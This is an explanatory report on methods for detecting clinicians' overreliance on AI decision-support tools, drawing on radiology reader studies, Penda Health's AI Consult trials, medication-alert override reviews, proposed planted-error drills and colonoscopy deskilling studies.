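log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline + slope × session number + reader's own tendency

The left side is the log-odds of acceptance. The slope is the change in those log-odds from one session to the next, and the last term allows some readers to have higher acceptance rates than others across all sessions. The final row of the table converts the estimates into acceptance rates for a typical reader.

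| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers | Senior radiology trainees |
| Slope per session | −0.010 | 0.074 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.066 to 0.046 | 0.012 to 0.137 |
| *P* value | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Acceptance, session 1 to session 10 | 72% to 70% | 71% to 83% |

Agreement was stable at site 1 and rose at site 2, where the typical reader accepted about two more images out of 18 in the last session than in the first. The size of the rise is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 2 to about 18 percentage points over the whole study.

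The interval is probably also too narrow, because the model assumes that all readers at a site change at the same rate, and they did not. Luis and colleagues also charted a running total, called a cumulative sum, for each reader. At site 2, each acceptance added 0.3 to the total and each rejection subtracted 0.7, so a reader who accepted the expected 70% of outputs would stay near zero. One reader drifted upwards, one drifted downwards and two showed no sustained trend. No reader's total crossed the control limits, which mark more change than chance would usually produce. With only four readers, whose trends differed, the result is weak evidence about radiology trainees in general.

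Even if the rise were certain, it would not show overreliance, because the study had no reference standard. The paper's abstract describes the pattern at site 2 as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but its results section states that the design cannot distinguish automation bias from well-founded trust. The trainees at site 2 reviewed images alongside their normal duties and on-call work, while the radiographers at site 1 had dedicated sessions. Tired trainees may have checked less. They may also have been learning what each product meant by its findings, which would be a good reason to reject fewer of them.

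FAMOS also charts the AI's own outputs, which could show whether the tool had changed. For each finding, a statistical model estimates the probability that the AI will report it, given the patient's age and sex. A running total rises when a new output fits doubled odds better than the expected odds, and falls when it fits the expected odds better. For example, if the expected probability is 10%, a positive output adds about 0.60 and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. A second chart tests for halved odds. The limits are set by simulation so that each chart has about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study.

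At site 1, the charts signalled for four findings across the two products, including too many reports of a mass in the centre of the chest. Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts at once, so some of these signals may be false alarms. They had no output charts for site 2, the site where agreement had risen, because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted them.

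The study took place outside live care. The readers' only task was to judge the AI, no patient depended on their answers, and neither developer updated its product during the study. FAMOS shows that a hospital can collect and chart these signals automatically. It doesn't show whether a signal would help the hospital find real overreliance, or how large a change should prompt action. El Arab and colleagues found that the wider literature has not settled on thresholds for action either.

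### Why rare errors make detection slow

A hospital that wants to measure overreliance, and not only agreement, has to look at cases in which the tool was wrong. There are few of these if the tool is any good. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong outputs, and the hospital wants to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of wrong outputs it needs is:

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

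Collecting 81 wrong outputs takes 1,620 cases if the tool is wrong in 5% of them, and 8,100 if it is wrong in 1%. Somebody also has to identify the wrong outputs, usually by waiting for test results or asking experts to review the cases.

Detecting a change takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong outputs from 30% to 50%, the hospital would need about 1,860 cases from before the change and as many from after it, so that each period included about 93 wrong outputs. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, it would need about 7,100 cases from each period. A clinician who uses the tool on 100 patients a month would take nearly six years to reach 7,100 cases, so the hospital can rarely use logs to identify an individual who has become too trusting.

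Omission errors in screening are the hardest to measure. If four in every thousand women screened have breast cancer and the software misses a fifth of the cancers, it gives a false negative for 0.08% of the women screened. Collecting 81 false negatives would take about 101,000 mammograms. One hospital can't collect that many, although a national screening programme could.

The overall agreement rate reacts faster only because it includes all the cases in which the tool was right, which is also why it barely changes when overreliance increases. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians go from accepting 30% of its errors to accepting 60%, total agreement rises by 1.5 percentage points. A slightly healthier group of patients could produce the same rise. Accepting more errors can explain all of a 12-point rise, like the one at the second FAMOS site, only if the tool is wrong in at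 least 12% of cases. That is possible in FAMOS, where a single mistaken finding made the whole output wrong.

These figures are also minimums. They are calculated as if each case were independent, but errors cluster by clinician and type of case. They also count every accepted error, including those the clinician would have made without the tool.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

The most detailed evidence from real use comes from Penda Health, whose clinics have used two versions of a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care. In the first version, the officer pressed a button to get advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The second version runs automatically as the officer fills in the record. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one.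 The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then leave the decision unchanged.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits in which officers had used the first version. The system had stored the officer's notes from before the advice, the advice and the final notes, so a panel of Kenyan doctors could see what had changed. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. In 67 of these (58%), the recommendation appeared at least partly in the final notes, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In the logs that Obong'o and colleagues analysed, officers had rated 31% of the tool's answers and given 99.5% of those a thumbs up. The two samples differ, but the ratings were clearly a poor guide to how often the tool was wrong.

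The 58% figure is the closest available estimate of the rate of commission errors with a language model in live care. Even a review of nearly 1,500 visits found only 115 harmful responses, so the margin of error is about 9 points. Agweyu and colleagues compare the figure with the 22% of beneficial advice that officers acted on, and conclude that officers were much more likely to follow harmful guidance.

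That contrast may be partly a result of how the panel counted. A later audit of the most serious cases found that, in most of them, the model had failed to flag a problem, such as a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who changed nothing would appear to have adopted harmful advice after a response like that, but to have ignored the advice if it was good. Officers made no changes in response to the model in 62% of visits, so inaction alone would raise the apparent adoption rate for harmful advice and lower it for good advice. Some of the 67 were real commission errors, including a case in which an officer followed the model and prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. It is unknown how many of the others would have happened without the model.

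Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the second version with a comparison group, which the first study lacked. OpenAI funded the work, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper. Penda gave the tool to about half of its officers, chosen at random. For the rest, the tool ran in "shadow mode", analysing each visit and logging its response but displaying nothing. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025.

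Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red. As Korom and colleagues acknowledge, a high rate could mean that officers had not seen the alerts, had not read them or had deliberately rejected them. In the first weeks, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. When Penda's staff watched officers at work, they found that the system often responded too late. Some officers also wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. In the log, an alert that arrived too late would have looked like one the officer had rejected.

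Penda made the software faster, revised its prompts and alert thresholds, and began coaching officers. It also showed each officer their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the shadow group. Both groups had the same software and similar patients, so easier cases or looser thresholds are unlikely to have caused the fall.

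Independent physicians rated a random sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with AI Consult and diagnostic errors 6% less common, but both differences could be due to chance. After the coaching began, treatment errors were 13% less common and diagnostic errors 16% less common. Officers' decisions therefore improved as they accepted more alerts, which suggests that they had mostly been ignoring good alerts. A hospital that saw only the rising acceptance might have wrongly concluded that officers were becoming overreliant on the tool.

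However, the ranking changed what the left-in-red rate measures, because officers whose managers compare them with colleagues on how many red alerts they clear have a reason to follow doubtful ones. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally sound, so this pressure would mostly have pushed officers towards better decisions. A hospital with a less accurate tool could create overreliance this way and record the lower left-in-red rate as progress.

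The logs also show that the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues attribute this to officers learning to avoid common mistakes. The officers may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger a red response. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so their ratings can't fully separate better care from better documentation. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

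Neither trend measures omission errors, which would occur when the tool shows green. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green response on treatment, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits that ended with a green response on diagnosis. These percentages are rough because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also combine both groups of officers, and the shadow group never saw the green marks. To look for false reassurance, researchers could take the visits in which the first response was green and compare the final error rates of officers who saw it and officers who did not. If seeing green led officers to stop checking, the AI group would do worse on these visits even though it did better overall.

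*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later clinical trial of the second version, run between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, slightly in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. Outcomes this rare are a poor measure of reliance. By one estimate quoted in the paper, detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients.

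The trial also had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Overreliance on bad advice can explain only a small share of the 716 unjustified responses. The panel considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 alerts, so at most 42 of the responses can have been commission errors caused by such advice. At most another 232 were refusals, which leaves at least 442 from officers who had at least partly followed advice that the panel had not faulted. The most likely explanation is that they had not followed it far enough. Underreliance was the more common problem, as in the earlier Penda studies.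 The review covered only red alerts, so it couldn't detect officers who were wrongly reassured by green.

### Resetting the baseline after a change

Every comparison over time needs a baseline, such as the 70% acceptance rate in the FAMOS reader charts. A baseline describes how particular clinicians responded to a particular version of a tool, and it stops being valid when either the developer or the hospital changes that version. In this invented example, a hospital raises an alert threshold to reduce false alarms, and its clinicians judge alerts exactly as they did before:

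| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 35 |
| False alerts | 60 | 15 |
| Correct alerts that clinicians act on | 90% | 90% |
| False alerts that clinicians act on | 30% | 30% |
| Overall acceptance | 54% | 72% |

Acceptance rises by 18 points even though clinicians defer to the tool as much as before. A chart that still used the old baseline would wrongly indicate overreliance and would miss the five patients who no longer trigger a correct alert.

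An old baseline can also hide overreliance. Suppose the hospital later returns to the old threshold, but clinicians have become careless and now act on 60% of false alerts, twice the earlier rate. Out of 100 alerts, they would act on 36 correct ones and 36 false ones, so overall acceptance would still be 72% and the chart would show no change.

A hospital can reset a baseline properly only if it knows that something changed. Each log entry should therefore include the model version, prompt and threshold that produced the output. This information is easy to lose with language models, because the supplier may update the model separately from the tool. In the 2025 trial, enrolment began in April, but Agweyu and colleagues list the May release of GPT-4o, so the model behind AI Consult may have changed partway through. Output charts like those in FAMOS can help reveal unannounced changes. Whatever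 the legal minimum, the hospital should also keep its logs for much longer than 30 days, the limit that caused Luis and colleagues to lose their data.

Shadow mode offers a better comparison than a fixed baseline. When Penda revised its prompts and thresholds, the new settings applied to both groups, so the shadow group showed what the left-in-red rate would be if officers did not see the alerts. A hospital that can't withhold a tool from some of its staff could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and display only one. It could then count how many outputs had changed and examine separately how clinicians respond to the unchanged ones. If clinicians start accepting more of the unchanged outputs, the increase is not due to a change in the outputs themselves.

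If the hospital resets its baseline to the first month after an update, any deference clinicians have developed over the previous years becomes part of the new baseline. Keeping the old records of how often clinicians accepted wrong outputs makes this less likely, although the comparison is imperfect because the new version's errors may be harder to spot.

Frequent updates make the sample-size problem worse. A department that uses a tool on 400 patients a month needs about four months to collect the 1,620 cases in the earlier calculation. If the developer releases a new version every three months, the department will not collect enough wrong outputs from any one version to estimate how often its clinicians accept them.

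## Case review and planted errors in live use

A hospital can fill gaps in its logs by asking experts to review whether an output was right. To estimate what a clinician would have decided without the tool, it can ask a colleague to judge the case unaided, record the clinician's view before the advice appears, or hide the advice in some cases. It can also plant an error, so that it knows beforehand that the advice is wrong. All of these methods take staff time or interfere with clinical work, and there is little evidence on how well they detect overreliance in live care.

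### Why reviewing overrides is not enough

Hospitals have the most experience reviewing medication alerts. Pharmacists or doctors take a sample of alerts that prescribers overrode, read the patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. Researchers typically wrote separate criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience, and revised them until they agreed. For example, overriding a dose alert might count as appropriate if the patient had already tolerated that dose.

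Reviewers in the same study usually agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. For drug-interaction alerts, it was 0% in one study and over 80% in others. Some of this variation comes from differences between hospitals and alert systems, and some may come from the criteria. A hospital can therefore learn more by tracking its own rate under fixed criteria than by comparing itself with others. The judgements seem to matter for patients, since all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

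The method is a good model for reviewing overreliance, but the sample has to come from outputs that clinicians accepted and cases in which the tool displayed nothing. Overreliance occurs in those cases, so a hospital could review thousands of overrides without finding any.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed both kinds of response. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The log listed 200 as overridden and 182 as not overridden. After reading the charts, the reviewers classified them as follows, leaving out six cases that they couldn't decide:

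| | Physician followed the alert | Physician overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | 13 | 15 |
| Alert inappropriate | 8 | 340 |

In eight cases, the physician followed an inappropriate alert and the reviewers judged that response wrong. These are the likely commission errors, and a review of overrides alone would have missed all of them. They make up 8 of the 21 alerts that physicians followed (38%), but this share can't be applied elsewhere because the numbers are small and the researchers chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant. The reviewers also often disagreed at first about whether a physician's response was appropriate (kappa 0.28) and settled these cases by discussion.

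The charts also showed that the log did not reliably record whether physicians had accepted an alert. Physicians often dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again. Park and colleagues counted this as an override if the physician re-entered the order within 48 hours. By that definition, physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts that the log listed as not overridden. Before reviewing "accepted" outputs, a hospital therefore needs to check that the clinician's final action matched the advice.

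### Choosing which accepted outputs to review

Reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs wastes most of the reviewers' time. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and clinicians accept 30% of its wrong outputs and all of its right ones. Only about 1.6% of accepted outputs would be wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about three errors.

The hospital can find more errors by oversampling cases in which the tool was probably wrong, such as those where a later test contradicts the output, another doctor's report disagrees with it, or the patient returns with the same complaint. It can identify these cases if it keeps the linked records of outputs, actions and outcomes that Kirchhoff and colleagues propose. To find omission errors, it also has to include cases in which the tool gave no warning.

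The hospital should still review a small random sample of the remaining cases, because some errors leave no warning sign. To estimate the total number of wrong outputs that clinicians followed, it scales up the count in each group:

Estimated total = sum over groups of (errors found × cases in group ÷ cases reviewed)

Reviewers should record their own answer using the chart as it stood when the clinician made the decision, without seeing the tool's output or the later outcome. Seeing the output may sway them, as it may have swayed the clinician, and knowing the outcome may make a difficult diagnosis look obvious. They can then look at the output and, if necessary, the later results to determine the correct answer.

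An early audit of Penda Health's AI Consult shows how much the choice of reviewers and criteria can matter. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the tool's first version. The team rated the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), giving 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. One case had too little documentation to rate. The team found no unsafe advice but many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct advice.

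The independent panel that later examined 1,469 visits with the same version judged 7.8% of responses potentially harmful. If that rate had applied to the 99 rated cases, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The panel may have used a broader definition of harm, since many of its most serious cases involved a problem that the model had failed to flag. Penda's team may also have been more lenient because its own organisation built the tool. A hospital can reduce both problems by defining errors in writing before the review starts and including reviewers from outside the team that runs the tool.

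### Edited drafts can still contain the error

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that a hospital can't assume a doctor has checked a message drafted by a language model just because the doctor edited it. In the simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

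At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. Even so, 15 of the 20 said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

These figures don't show how many doctors would have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. A doctor who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed might have given the outdated advice anyway. The ketoacidosis case is better evidence of overreliance, because only five of the 20 doctors flagged the draft even though it missed textbook signs that a primary care doctor should recognise.

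Doctors seem more sceptical of drafts in live care. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. But researchers often measure these edits by how much of the text changed, which doesn't distinguish correcting a dangerous omission from adding a friendly greeting. A hospital should therefore sample both edited and unedited drafts, and check whether any errors remained in the message the patient received.

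### Estimating the clinician's unaided decision

Expert review can show that a clinician followed wrong advice, but not whether the clinician would have made the same mistake without it. In a blinded second reading, another clinician of similar experience judges the case without seeing the tool's output or the first clinician's decision. If the second clinician gets it right, the first could probably have done so without the tool. This requires one more reading per sampled case, or no extra readings where two people already read every case and the hospital can hide the tool from one of them.

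A second reading can be misleading if the cases are poorly chosen. Suppose half of all doctors would miss a certain kind of faint fracture, with or without the tool. If the hospital selects X-rays on which the first doctor missed such a fracture, a second doctor will find about half of the fractures, and the tool will seem to have misled the first doctor even if it had no influence. The hospital should instead select all the cases in which the tool was wrong, including those where the first doctor overrode it, and compare the first and second doctors' error rates on those cases. This comparison is still imperfect because the second doctor hasn't met the patient and may have come to read X-rays as the tool does after using it on other days.

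Recording the clinician's own decision before the advice appears lets reviewers compare it with the same clinician's final decision, rather than comparing different people. It also provides the data needed to calculate the reliance ratios. Penda's first version did this with almost no extra work, because it saved officers' notes from before the advice. Where advice normally appears first, the hospital would have to delay it and add a step to each case. Clinicians in a hurry might enter a placeholder, and they may have had a plan even if their early notes are incomplete.

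The more serious weakness is that writing down an answer may make clinicians stick to it, so the hospital could find little overreliance in the recorded cases and wrongly assume the same about the rest. It could test for this by asking for a first decision in a random half of cases and comparing how often clinicians follow wrong outputs in each half.

Randomly withholding the tool's advice gives the best evidence of how that advice affects clinicians' decisions. The tool analyses every case but hides its output in a random few, and the hospital compares how often clinicians make the same mistakes as the tool when its output is shown and when it is hidden. The same clinicians work with and without advice, as in the simulated consultations in Spain, whereas Penda's shadow mode hid the tool from some clinicians altogether.

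The main drawback of withholding outputs is that patients lose good advice. Collecting the 81 wrong outputs in the earlier sample-size calculation would mean withholding 1,620 outputs, of which 1,539 would be right. The hospital can limit the harm by revealing the output after the clinician records a decision but before anyone acts on it. The screen must also state that the advice is hidden, or a clinician may take the blank space as an all-clear. This notice will probably make clinicians look harder, so the comparison is a better test of what they could have noticed than of how they would work if the hospital had never bought the tool.

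Withholding selected recommendations can also reduce automation bias, as in a strategy that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite. A hospital can't measure overreliance from those cases in the same way, because they may differ from cases where the advice is shown.

### Planted errors

With all of these methods, the hospital has to wait for the tool to make a mistake and then recognise it. The hospital can avoid the wait by planting errors. The best-known precedent is in airport security, where software inserts a false image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. After the screener has responded or missed it, a message reveals that the threat wasn't real. This lets supervisors measure how often screeners catch threats that almost never appear in ordinary work.

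However, the airport test measures whether people notice a threat, not whether they defer to a machine's advice about it. The risks also differ, because the bag is still at the checkpoint when the message appears and someone can examine it again, while a patient may already have gone home.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into AI advice and checks whether the user rejects it. They cite phishing tests, in which companies send fake scam emails to their staff, as a precedent. They set out five steps: choose the type of error, assess the risk, run the drill, check for unintended harm, and correct any overreliance.

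The paper's medical example is an assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients. In about one draft in a thousand, the language model would be instructed to add a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send the draft, the system would block it and flag the doctor as possibly overreliant. The hospital would then tell the doctor about the mistake, and it could provide training if many doctors missed these errors.

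A model told to mislead may produce an error that is too obvious, too subtle or too dangerous, so someone would need to check each planted error before the doctor sees it. The proposed rate of one error per thousand drafts is also too low to judge individual doctors. A doctor who handles 20 drafts a day for 250 days would see five planted errors a year, and one who catches 90% of errors would still have a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five. The hospital can learn much more by pooling the results of a hundred doctors, which would give it about 500 planted errors a year.

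A failed drill doesn't prove overreliance either. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, and a drill doesn't measure unaided performance. Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors' own emails are generally accurate, which is reasonable for basic medical facts but less so for recently changed guidance. A hospital could check this assumption by asking other doctors to answer the same messages without a draft.

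Planted omissions are harder to make safe. A system can block a doctor from sending a false message, but if it suppresses a true warning of sepsis, the doctor may do nothing, and there is no action to block. The system would have to restore the warning after a fixed delay, and that delay could harm the patient. Suppressing a mark on a non-urgent scan is less dangerous, because the software can restore the mark before the radiologist signs the report.

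Hunter and colleagues propose a trial of drills but present no results from them. About 150 medical students would answer multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial could show whether drills reduce overreliance in an exam, but not whether they are safe or informative on a ward. None of the studies discussed here planted errors in the advice given to clinicians treating real patients, so the argument for doing this rests on analogy and on experiments with invented or old cases.

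### Ethical objections and safeguards

The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm a patient who gets no benefit from the test. Intercepting the doctor's action reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A doctor who reads a false dose in a draft may repeat it by phone or remember it for the next patient, even if the system blocks the message. The hospital would therefore need to reveal every planted error promptly, whether or not the doctor tried to act on it. It would also need a fallback in case the blocking software failed.

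Hunter and colleagues advise caution where decisions are urgent, open-ended or irreversible. They suggest that managers time drills to avoid emergencies and that some doctors have the right to suspend the drills. Where the risk remains too high, they recommend a separate training environment. Practice cases there pose no risk to patients, but clinicians know that nothing is at stake, which is also a weakness of the tests a hospital can run before introducing the tool.

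Another objection is that planted errors deceive staff. A hospital can ask for their consent in advance by explaining that planted errors will appear, how it will use the results and who will see them, without revealing when the errors will come. Staff who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual, so a drill could underestimate overreliance. This matters less in a permanent programme, because the extra checking would also protect patients from the tool's real errors.

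Planted errors may also damage trust in the tool and between staff and managers. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff could become anxious, reject good advice or switch to unmonitored AI systems from the internet. They recommend monitoring morale and debriefing users after each drill. Clinicians who come to assume that any strange output is a test may also stop reporting real faults. A single reporting button that immediately shows whether the error was planted would help. Hunter and colleagues also propose warnings and then a course for people who keep failing the drills. With only about five drills a year, a hospital would do better to keep individual results out of performance reviews.

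For most hospitals, reviewing real errors is a better place to start than planting errors. It exposes no patient to additional wrong advice and shows how staff respond to the mistakes their tool actually makes. Planted errors are most useful when real errors are too rare to study and the system can reliably stop a wrong decision before it takes effect.

### A worked quarterly review

In this invented example, an emergency department uses software that marks fractures on X-rays. A doctor sees the marks and decides how to treat the patient. The next day, a radiologist reports on the same X-ray without access to the software's output or the doctor's decision. The department handles 3,000 X-rays in a quarter.

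Before the quarter begins, the hospital decides that it will change the workflow if doctors who see the software's errors are wrong at least 10 percentage points more often than doctors who don't. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend setting such thresholds in advance, according to local circumstances. Two experts then review 310 X-rays, concentrating on those where the software was probably wrong:

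| Group | X-rays | Reviewed | Software wrong | Doctor followed the wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist disagreed with software | 180 | 180 | 150 | 60 |
| Radiologist agreed, but patient returned within 14 days | 120 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 2,700 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

The reviewers find 65 wrong outputs that doctors followed. Scaling up each group gives an estimate of 60 + (4 × 3) + (1 × 30) = 102 for the whole quarter, or 3.4% of X-rays. The last term is very uncertain, because one error in a sample of 90 is compatible with anything from one to about 160 errors among the 2,700.

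To find out how many of these errors involved overreliance, the hospital takes all 150 X-rays in the first group on which the software was wrong and mixes them with 150 on which it was right. Emergency doctors from another site, with similar experience, read them without the software:

| Software's error | X-rays | Doctors with software wrong | Doctors without software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a fracture | 110 | 52 (47%) | 28 (25%) |
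| Marked a fracture that wasn't there | 40 | 8 (20%) | 8 (20%) |

False marks made no apparent difference. But when the software missed a fracture, the doctors who used it missed it 22 percentage points more often than the doctors at the other site, with a margin of error of about 12 points. This suggests that about 24 of the 52 missed fractures were omission errors, caused by the software not marking the fracture, and that the doctors would have missed the rest anyway. The doctors at the other site had fewer interruptions, which may explain some of the difference, but they couldn't examine the patients, which should have made them more likely to miss a fracture.

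The hospital should attend to the patients first. It has already recalled the first group because of the radiologist's report, but it still has to contact the five patients whose errors only the experts found. It should also review the 80 returning patients it didn't sample, since the results suggest that about eight of them also had a wrong output.

The 22-point difference exceeds the threshold, so the hospital changes the workflow. Doctors must now record "fracture" or "no fracture" before the software's result appears. If this takes 10 seconds per X-ray, it adds about eight hours of work a quarter across the department. The review takes about 36 hours, assuming each expert spends three minutes on an X-ray and each doctor at the other site spends one.

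The hospital then repeats the review to see whether the change worked. If the difference falls from 22 points to 11 in the next quarter, the improvement could still be due to chance. Confirming a fall of that size would take about nine months of reviews before the change and nine after, so there is good reason to start reviewing as soon as the tool goes live.

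## Clinicians' performance when the tool is taken away

The quarterly review compared doctors who had the tool with different doctors who didn't, so it can't show how well the first group would now read X-rays without the tool. A hospital needs to know this because every tool is sometimes unavailable, and a doctor who no longer reads well alone will struggle to notice when the tool is wrong.

Figures for assisted work can hide a decline in clinicians' unaided performance. Suppose a tool finds 90% of fractures and a doctor working alone finds 80%. If the doctor accepts every correct mark and also finds 80% of the fractures the tool misses, together they find 98%. If the doctor's own rate then falls to 65%, together they still find 96.5%, a drop the hospital would hardly notice. During an outage, the doctor would miss 35% of fractures instead of 20%. RSR wouldn't reveal the decline either,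 because a doctor who no longer recognises a faint fracture has no correct first answer to abandon.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the video. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

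*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a screening trial. The equipment switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so endoscopists had it only on some days. The researchers later compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

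Clinicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after design has no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had needed a colonoscopy, so they could not adjust for those reasons.

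Workload is another possible explanation for the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested it because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). But these counts cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less. The change in patients may have mattered more, if those further down the waiting list had fewer adenomas.

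A change in the patients would lower detection on all days, including those with AI. Detection on the days with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before anyone had used the tool, although the difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would also lower detection on all days, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall also varied greatly between centres. At the centre with the highest initial rate, detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. Without that centre, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, based on the published counts, and this smaller fall could be due to chance.

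If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience, and the study counted only 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or about 39 each. They probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma so quickly. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that users become less motivated and less focused. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Budzyń's study had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. The distinction matters because a hospital can correct a lapse in attention with feedback, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

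### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian team found no significant change in unaided performance:

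| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Colonoscopies with AI | 734 | 1,739 |
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When unaided work took place | Between days with AI | After AI had been removed |
| Finding that counted | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | 29.7%, 30.0% |
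| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The six experienced Norwegians, who had each performed over 1,000 colonoscopies, are the fairest comparison with the Polish endoscopists. Their detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2% (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, so a lasting six-point fall is unlikely. Given the number of colonoscopies in this group, the trial had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall, ignoring differences between endoscopists. For the less experienced group, the chance was about 60%. The trial can't rule out smaller falls, which are also compatible with the Polish result.

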